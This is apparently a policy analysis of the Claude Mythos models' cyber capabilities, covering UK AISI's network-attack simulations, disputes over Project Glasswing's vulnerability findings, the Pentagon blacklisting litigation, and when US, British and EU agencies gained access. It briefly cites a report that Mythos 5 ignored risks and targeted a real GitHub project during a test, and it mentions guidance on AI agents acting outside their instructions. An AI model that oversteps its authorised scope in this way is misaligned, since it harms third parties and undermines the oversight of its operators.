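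The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides independent evidence from a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

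Small improvements in reliability can greatly raise the success rate on a task this long. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake. At 90% per step, it would finish all 32 steps about 3% of the time. At 96%, it would finish about 27% of the time, which is close to the 3 in 10 that UK AISI observed. A model that does only slightly better on short exercises can therefore be much better at complete attacks.

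This may be why Mythos Preview looked less remarkable on the shorter exercises. It passed more than 85% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, but according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting real flaws, Anthropic measured 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

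In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, this is weak evidence that the newer version was better, because two equally good versions would show a difference at least this large in favour of the newer one almost one time in five. The result on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, is stronger evidence. Its network includes industrial equipment, and no model had completed the simulation before. The April version got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

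### The sceptics' case

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people had checked very few of its findings. The company claimed thousands of serious flaws, but its contractors had reviewed only 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those, and Anthropic extrapolated from that sample. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust. Soon after the launch, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, searched the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of flaws. It found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one credited explicitly to Project Glasswing.

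The later reviews suggest that most of the findings were real but that many were less serious than the model judged. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Maintainers might play down flaws in their own software, but they also know best which parts of it an attacker can reach. The 94% confirmation rate also slightly overstates the model's success, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

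The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). This service leaves the checking to maintainers, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 94% that the outside firms confirmed. But it suggests what a government office would face if it had the model and no specialists to check the findings.

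VulnCheck also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard showed 629. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave 217 as the result for all of Project Glasswing. That is too harsh, because both counts cover only Anthropic's own scans of open-source code and leave out the patches that partners made to their own products.

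VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have exploited only two of them. VulnCheck considers this a reason to doubt the danger. I'd be slow to draw that conclusion from published flaws, because the programme aims to get flaws patched before attackers learn of them, so the number would also be low if the programme were working.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further in June and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence on discovery partly supports him. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that by February Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, had already found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Carlini and colleagues themselves advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with public models, which could probably find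 many hundreds of flaws. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, though it may have searched harder the second time. Schneier's objection is weaker for exploits and long attacks, where the results showed a much clearer difference between the models.

UK AISI warned against overinterpreting its simulations, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

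Secret flaws may not be the most urgent problem for most defenders. An attacker doesn't need a zero-day to break into a hospital that reuses passwords and runs software with well-known holes. After its tests, UK AISI advised installing updates, controlling access, and keeping good logs. A small town council would gain more from these steps than from access to Mythos Preview. The council would still benefit if the maker of its operating system had the model, because it would receive the patches.

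### What a government without the model lacks

A government without the model lacks a list of the flaws in its own systems. It gets patches for commercial software like any other customer, but nobody outside the government is likely to search the code that runs its tax system or its weapons. It might also be unwilling to hand that code to a company, in which case it would need a copy of the model that runs on its own secure computers. Public models could find some of the flaws in the meantime, but they would be less help in showing which ones an attacker could chain into a serious attack.

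A government without access also has less warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. Officials who learn that writing an exploit now takes hours could shorten patching deadlines before criminals have a similar model. A company briefing can provide much of this warning without access, but the company chooses what goes into it. A government with access can run its own tests, as UK AISI did to see how Mythos Preview performed on a 32-step attack.

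The third thing a government without such a model lacks is advance notice that a flaw will be patched, which matters mainly to its intelligence agencies. Agencies keep some flaws secret so that they can use them, under rules that differ between governments. If a company's model finds one of these flaws, the company reports it, the maker patches it, and the agency can no longer use it against any target that installs the patch. Without notice, the agency might lose access in the middle of an operation.

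Such coincidences seem to be fairly common. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, the security company Aisle had found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates. These figures don't measure how often a model finds flaws that spies are using, and agencies are unlikely to publish that number. But if independent searchers often find the same flaws, an agency should expect to lose some of the flaws it uses.

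One drawback of giving an agency notice of flaws is that the agency could use them for attacks before makers patch them.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

In a hypothetical case, a ministry's servers run an open-source file-transfer program that has a flaw. The same government's intelligence agency found the flaw two years ago and has been using it against a foreign target without telling the ministry. Nobody in the government has the company's model.

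| Date | What the company knows | What the software maker knows | What the government knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Its model has found a flaw and demonstrated it | Nothing | The spies know of the flaw, but the ministry does not |
| 1 April | An outside firm has confirmed that the flaw is serious | Nothing | The same as before |
| 8 April | It has reported the flaw | The flaw exists and needs a patch | The spies don't know that a patch is coming |
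| 22 April | The patch is out | The patch is out, but most users have not installed it | The ministry learns of the flaw, and the spies learn that someone else found it |
| 12 May | Nothing new | Nothing new | The ministry has finished installing the patch |
| 6 June | It publishes the full details | The details are public | Everyone can read the details |

The month before confirmation is invented, but plausible given the backlog. The maker takes two weeks to release a patch, which is the average Anthropic gave, and the details come out 45 days later, as is usual in the industry. If the maker had not released a patch, the customary 90-day wait before disclosure, counted from the report, would have ended on 7 July.

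The company knew of the flaw 52 days before the ministry did. With the model, the ministry might have found the flaw itself in March and disconnected the servers from the internet until a patch arrived. It might also have missed the flaw, since a search depends partly on luck. A confidential warning from the company on 1 April, or from the ministry's own spies at any time in the previous two years, would have been cheaper and more certain.

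The most dangerous period for the ministry is probably the 20 days after 22 April. Anyone can then study the patch, and an attacker with a good enough model could build an exploit within hours. Access to the company's model would do little to shorten this period if the ministry is slow to install updates.

### How long the lead lasts

By May, OpenAI, like Anthropic, had a restricted model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber (The Hacker News, 2026). In UK AISI's tests that month, the newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5, according to Shah's report, but both models did much better than the institute had expected.

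UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

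Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview on 24 February, and UK AISI published its comparison of that model with GPT-5.5 on 13 May. Anthropic therefore had at most about eleven weeks in which no other company was known to have a comparable model. The actual period was shorter, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could test it.

A rival's restricted model doesn't help most attackers or governments. Open-weight models matter more for misuse because users can remove their safeguards. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for open-weight models held for a jump as large as April's Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in October or November 2026.

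Defenders may need longer than that to use their head start. By 2 November, almost seven months after the announcement, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Carlini and colleagues expect models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzing did, because developers will use them to find flaws before releasing software. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if companies release such models carelessly.

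A government that obtains an equally good model six months late doesn't get the list of flaws the company has built up in the meantime. It has to pay for its own search and check the results. It may find many of the same flaws, but it won't know which ones it missed unless the company tells it.

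## Which US agencies had Mythos Preview, and when

The NSA was using Mythos Preview within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. CISA, which defends civilian government networks, waited about nine weeks, and some other departments still had no access in early June. Most of these dates come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, because the agencies said very little.

### Briefings and tests in April

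CISA and CAISI both heard about the model early. Just after the announcement, an unnamed Anthropic official told Defense One that bringing the government in early had been "a priority from the start". The official gave no dates, so CISA may have had weeks of warning or only a few days. Anthropic also had an interest in seeming cooperative, since it was fighting the Defense Department in court at the time.

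The briefing may have helped CISA warn power companies and banks about what was coming, but it didn't let CISA's staff search code with the model. CAISI had reportedly been testing the model by 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, which did not give a source for this. Such tests could inform officials, but they did not let other departments use the model.

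### The NSA gets the model first

On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. One source said the NSA was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. The NSA did not respond to Axios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

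Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, though other organisations were mostly using it to scan their own systems for flaws. On 4 June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. In late June the New York Times reported that NSA analysts had been testing the model in classified settings and were impressed, as Reuters' *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* noted.

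Three news organisations separately reported that the NSA had the model, so this is fairly well established. The offensive use is less certain. If the report is right, the NSA had Anthropic engineers to help it get results. No civilian agency is reported to have had such help.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The dispute began the previous winter, when the two sides were renegotiating a contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision.

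The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Some defence officials replied that the company had shown it might not be available when the military needed it. This worry is reasonable, because a commander who plans an operation around software needs to know that the supplier will not object halfway through.

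The talks failed in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would treat Anthropic as a *supply chain risk*, a label officials had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label allows the department to exclude a company's products from its purchases and from its contractors' work for it.

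The NSA probably used the model anyway because it wanted the capability and the two exceptions did not rule out this use. Looking for flaws in software, even a foreign government's, is neither domestic surveillance nor an autonomous weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, came close to saying this in May. He told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and patching flaws, and that officials were handling it across the whole government. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that draws on CNBC's reporting.

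The NSA was apparently not the only exception to the designation. CNBC also reported that the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed. None of these accounts explains how the department's lawyers justified the exceptions.

CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, got Mythos Preview about two months after an agency inside Hegseth's department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so Hegseth's designation did not apply to it directly, although President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

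### How the dispute stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, winning one case and losing the other.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a military procurement law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order by Hegseth barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

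The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains how the courts read the two laws in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin had read the first law as requiring the supplier to have a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court did not dispute this, but it read FASCSA as having no such requirement, so a supplier with good intentions could still be a risk if its product might fail at a bad moment. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

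The government's main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it. The judges were satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

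This is thin evidence that Claude would fail in a war. But the court only had to decide whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it deferred to him because the case concerned national security. The ruling is therefore little evidence of how reliable the model is, but it establishes, for now, that a company can lose defence business by restricting what the military may do with its model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It argued that the judges had read a law written for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any government contractor. A week later, 17 former senior national security officials supported the company. They objected that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards, and they cited the Pentagon's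 continuing interest in Mythos as an example of what the country could lose through the exclusion.

On 18 November the administration asked the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic's request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

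The administration has not been united either. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic has described publicly. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not using it for war activities, supply chain activities or things the company refuses to do. His answer does not rule out the NSA continuing to look for software flaws with Claude.

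### CISA's nine weeks

On 21 April, Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that CISA did not have Mythos Preview. More than 40 companies and other organisations had the model. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The Treasury was already negotiating for its own access, and Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, was among the officials seeking access for civilian agencies more generally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles on 17 April. Axios's sources expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon.

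On 22 April, Reuters reported that unauthorised users had gained access to the model through an outside vendor. These details come second-hand from *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin whose accuracy its publisher, California's state cybersecurity centre (CAL-CSIC), explicitly does not guarantee. If the report is correct, limiting access to a short list of approved users did not keep the model secure, and people Anthropic had never approved could use it about seven weeks before CISA could.

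By late April the White House was working on a plan to bring Anthropic back into government, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026), and agencies across the government wanted Mythos. Around the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, citing concerns about security and computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to one unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

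It is unclear why CISA had to wait. Anthropic chose the first participants, and Axios could not tell whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed the agency down. But by June the White House seems to have been a large part of the problem for civilian agencies. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos* (2026) draws on interviews with five unnamed people about the frustrations of chief information officers, who run the departments' computer systems. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, even though a judge had already called the administration's actions against the company "arbitrary and capricious". Others complained that the Office of the National Cyber Director had told them nothing. Anthropic had stepped in with its own briefings in early May.

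Cairncross's office may not deserve all the blame. Another of the five said the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access, and that some of the chief information officers were mainly asking for instructions, while others wanted to know why they had no access at all.

CISA got Mythos Preview around 10 June. On 11 June, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026) quoted a White House official who called access "imminent". About a week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (Defense One, 2026) cited a US official and a second unnamed person, who said CISA had received full access around a week before.

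CISA had waited about nine weeks since the announcement on 7 April. Its access lag was longer, because many of Anthropic's partners had received the model several weeks before the announcement.

### CISA's search of government code

The first sign that CISA was doing something useful with the model came on 6 July. Three unnamed people told Reuters the agency was using Mythos to scan government *code repositories*, where programmers keep source code. One of them said CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was responsible for the work. That team assesses other agencies' security and stages practice attacks on them.

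Two of the sources said the audits had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had searched, what kinds of flaws it had found or how serious they were. A large number is roughly what one would expect given the results of Anthropic's own scans of open-source software.

Still, CISA had started within four weeks of getting access. It was also working on the government's own code, which outsiders are least likely to examine.

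In October Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, said publicly that his team had used a frontier model on a widely used piece of technology. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, the team turned a fairly minor flaw, which could stop a system working, into a way for an attacker to run programs on it remotely. His remarks are good evidence that CISA could use some advanced model to analyse flaws by the autumn, but he did not name the model, so they don't confirm that it was Mythos.

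### What an agency needs besides access

CISA was short of staff when it received the model. It had lost more than a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, and Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that this could eliminate up to 766 full-time posts, about a quarter of the staff. The agency had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

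CISA may still have been able to run the model after these cuts. Axios also reported that many of the remaining employees were experienced and that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. Some experts had doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. The greater danger is that CISA finds flaws but lacks the people to do much about them. One industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share intelligence with. A hospital or water company that needs help with a flaw might not know whom to contact either.

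The consulting firm Booz Allen, a member of Project Glasswing, said that one of its analysts had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days. It said such a review would once have taken a larger team several months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen sells this kind of work, so the claim deserves some caution, and it covers the review but not the repairs. But if it is even roughly right, a small CISA team could search a great deal of government code.

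The bottleneck would then be confirming and fixing the flaws, and Anthropic advises public-sector technology chiefs to set aside more staff for this. Gazlay wants proof that an attacker could use a flaw before he tells anyone to act, and he said agencies can safely ignore most vulnerabilities. A flaw matters more in a system that faces the internet than in one that only a few employees can reach. An office can make this judgement quickly if it has good records of what software it runs and where. Otherwise, it may spend weeks on flaws in programs it doesn't use.

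Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle for a single agency. Anthropic's thorough search of the OpenBSD operating system cost just under $20,000. At that price per repository, searching 138 repositories would cost at most about $2.8 million, or 0.4% of the proposed cut to CISA's budget. This is a rough estimate because repositories vary enormously in size. The supply of computing power could be a harder limit than its price, because all of Anthropic's customers share its chips. This may be why the White House cited computing power when it opposed the wider rollout in April.

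Providing access on secure networks is harder. An agency that uses a model over the internet has to send its source code to someone else's computers, which it may not be allowed to do if the code is secret or subject to export controls. The NSA was reportedly testing Mythos in classified settings by late June. For other agencies, an important step came on 30 November, when Mythos 5.2 became available in AWS GovCloud, the first cloud region where approved customers could use Mythos on material covered by the US arms export rules.

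Much of that material belongs to defence contractors, who may now have a suitable place to run the model. But while the FASCSA designation stands, using the model in work for the Defense Department exposes them to a legal risk that civilian agencies do not face.

An agency that has the model also needs permission to use it. Even after CISA got Mythos Preview, the national cyber director's office had not set clear rules for how CISA should use it, according to Defense One's unnamed official. One idea under discussion in June was for CISA to scan all the departments' networks, starting with flaws visible from the internet. This could be quicker than giving the model to every department. But a department has to open its repositories before anyone can read its source code, and testing suspected flaws on a live system may crash it. Someone has to settle in advance who may run the search, which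 systems it may cover, and who will repair any damage.

Unlike agencies that defend networks, CAISI needs to understand a new model within a few weeks, well enough for its findings to affect what officials do. That takes people who could earn much more at the companies whose models they test. The pay caps and slow hiring that Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood described across the government would presumably hurt CAISI more than most offices, because it competes directly with AI companies for staff.

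Its work has also grown. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the centre, with the NSA and CISA, published ten recommended practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions. Staff who write such advice have less time for testing, unless the centre has hired more people.

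One of Defense One's unnamed sources said in June that access to Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet". Some chief information officers had already decided not to wait for it and were working with industry to hear about flaws sooner, install patches faster and automate more repairs. An agency that did this well may have gained more by June than one that had the model but no instructions for using it.

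### Access by agency

The table lists the main reports in date order. "Fair" means at least two unnamed sources, and "weak" means a single unnamed source, an unstated source or a second-hand account.

| Body | Date in 2026 | Kind of access | Strength of sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and CAISI | By early April | Briefing by Anthropic | Weak: an unnamed company official (Defense One) |
| NSA | By 19 April | Use of the model | Fair: two unnamed sources (Axios), with later reports by two newspapers |
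| CAISI | By 21 April | Testing | Weak: source not stated (Axios) |
| Treasury | 21 April | Negotiating for access | Weak: source not stated (Axios) |
| CISA | 21 April | No access | Fair: two unnamed sources (Axios) |
| NSA | By 4 June | Offensive operations, with Anthropic engineers on site | Weak: Financial Times report, relayed by The Indian Express |
| Several civilian departments | Early June | No access, or no guidance on using it | Fair: five unnamed people (Defense One) |
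| CISA | About 10 June | Full access | Fair: an unnamed US official and a second unnamed person (Defense One) |
| CISA | By 6 July | Searching government code for flaws | Fair: three unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| Vetted public-sector security teams | From 30 November | Use of Mythos 5.2, the successor model, in AWS GovCloud | Strong: Anthropic's own announcement |

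## How governments outside the United States sought access

Foreign governments, like American agencies, depended on Anthropic's choice of partners for access. From June they also needed the US government not to block it. Britain was already testing Mythos Preview by the April announcement, while the first report that the European Union's cyber agency had a Mythos model came in September.

### Britain, Germany and the EU in April

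The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos and published its test results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, a news report from around the start of June, called Britain the only foreign government known to have gained access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute had already acted on its findings, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The published tests did not cover the government's own systems.

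British access continued, with at least one interruption. The institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. In July it apparently ran a test of Mythos 5, which it later reviewed jointly with Anthropic (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). In September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. By November it was again testing a model before release, the one behind Mythos 5.2.

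Germany had much less access. Claudia Plattner, president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said in April that her agency had not been able to test the model but had learned something about how it worked from talking to its developers (*Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026). She still took Anthropic's claims very seriously. According to ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic*, she thought such models might eventually leave software with no unknown flaws of the classic kind. She also asked how long tools this powerful would stay on the open market, which she considered a question of national and European security.

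Politico spoke to officials at eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, was in regular contact with Anthropic but would not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

Central bankers were worried too. US authorities had called the heads of the most important banks to a crisis meeting about the model, according to heise's *Anthropic*. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have access, partly to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). A European bank competing with JPMorganChase, one of Anthropic's launch partners, had an obvious reason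 to agree.

### The EU's 156 days

The Commission spent April and May asking for the model. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said that her office had held some discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access. Parliament had also invited Anthropic, which declined, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports these details in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Also in May, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access.

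European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic in person for access to Mythos (Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

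The two sides then had to agree on terms. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source close to the talks who said the EU needed a framework for "secure access" on its side. The Financial Times, as relayed by heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, also reported difficulty over how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. This concern is reasonable, because an agency that searches its own network with a company's model may reveal the network's weaknesses to that company.

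On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US government lifted the order on 30 June, but Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations. On 1 July, the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer of access had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

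On 10 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but ENISA was not getting that version, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported.

Regnier's statement came 156 days, just over five months, after the April announcement. ENISA may have started a few days before he spoke. The wait breaks down as follows, assuming the offer was made on 1 June.

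| Period in 2026 | Days | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | 55 | Anthropic had made no offer |
| 1 June to 12 June | 11 | The two sides had not agreed on terms |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | The US order barred foreign nationals |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Mythos 5 was limited to approved US organisations, and talks continued |

The order was in force for only 18 of the 156 days. Over a third of the wait passed before Anthropic had offered anything. The last 72 days are the hardest to explain, because either a continuing American restriction or unfinished negotiations could have caused the delay.

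The order also doesn't fully explain why ENISA went without any Mythos model in June. Mythos 5 did not come out until 9 June, so the original offer was probably for Mythos Preview, which the quoted part of the order does not mention. Perhaps Anthropic was wary of antagonizing the government, or perhaps the EU's secure arrangements weren't ready.

ENISA may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA received. A configuration with stricter safeguards would limit what ENISA can learn.

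### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI approached the Commission while Anthropic was still withholding access. In May George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. The model was presumably GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted security model at the time. Osborne said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

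The offer also made business sense for OpenAI. European officials were annoyed with its main rival, and helping to protect a government's networks could make it easier to sell that government other things.

It is less clear how soon ENISA could use any model. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in late June, so ENISA probably got the cyber version no earlier than that. If this was the first OpenAI model ENISA received, it had waited well over a month after Osborne's letter.

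OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it in some configuration within about a week. The EU therefore had one of the strongest available models for cybersecurity while it was still waiting for a Mythos model that had come out in June. By then, the secret model gap was narrower for the EU than one might assume from the dispute with Anthropic.

### How far Washington controlled foreign access

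Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported the White House's first known intervention, an objection to wider access, in late April. Anthropic's plan would have brought the number of organisations with access to about 120. The reports describe these organisations as companies, so they are weak evidence that Washington was already keeping the model from foreign governments. The objection also does not seem to have held for long, since Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries on 2 June. By September the programme included NATO, according to Techzine.

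The June order was binding and is much better documented. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter, which covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside of the United States". Anthropic's statements show that the government also decided who could regain access. On 26 June the company said officials had notified it that Mythos 5 "can be redeployed to a set of US organizations" that run and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. In its 30 June update, Anthropic said it was also working with the government on a programme to widen access further.

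There is less evidence about what happened after that. Business Standard reported that foreign access to Mythos 5 remained "in limbo" over the summer. But if the British institute did run the July test, its testers had the model during this period, and the US government may have made an exception for them. Nobody has explained publicly whether Anthropic or the US government kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain and the EU in September.

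Anthropic spoke in favour of sharing with allies within an American framework. At the G7 summit in France in June, its chief executive and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an international coalition led by the United States, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The coalition would set binding rules, including on access to advanced models, and exclude adversaries from trade in chips. European leaders left without a commitment on access. According to RUSI's analysis, they did not discuss the June order and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

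In practice, a foreign government that wanted Mythos 5 over the summer needed both Anthropic and the US government to agree. There is no sign that the US government stopped OpenAI from giving Astra to ENISA in September, so American control seems to have depended on the model and the timing. That makes it hard for allies to plan.

### What Britain had that the EU lacked

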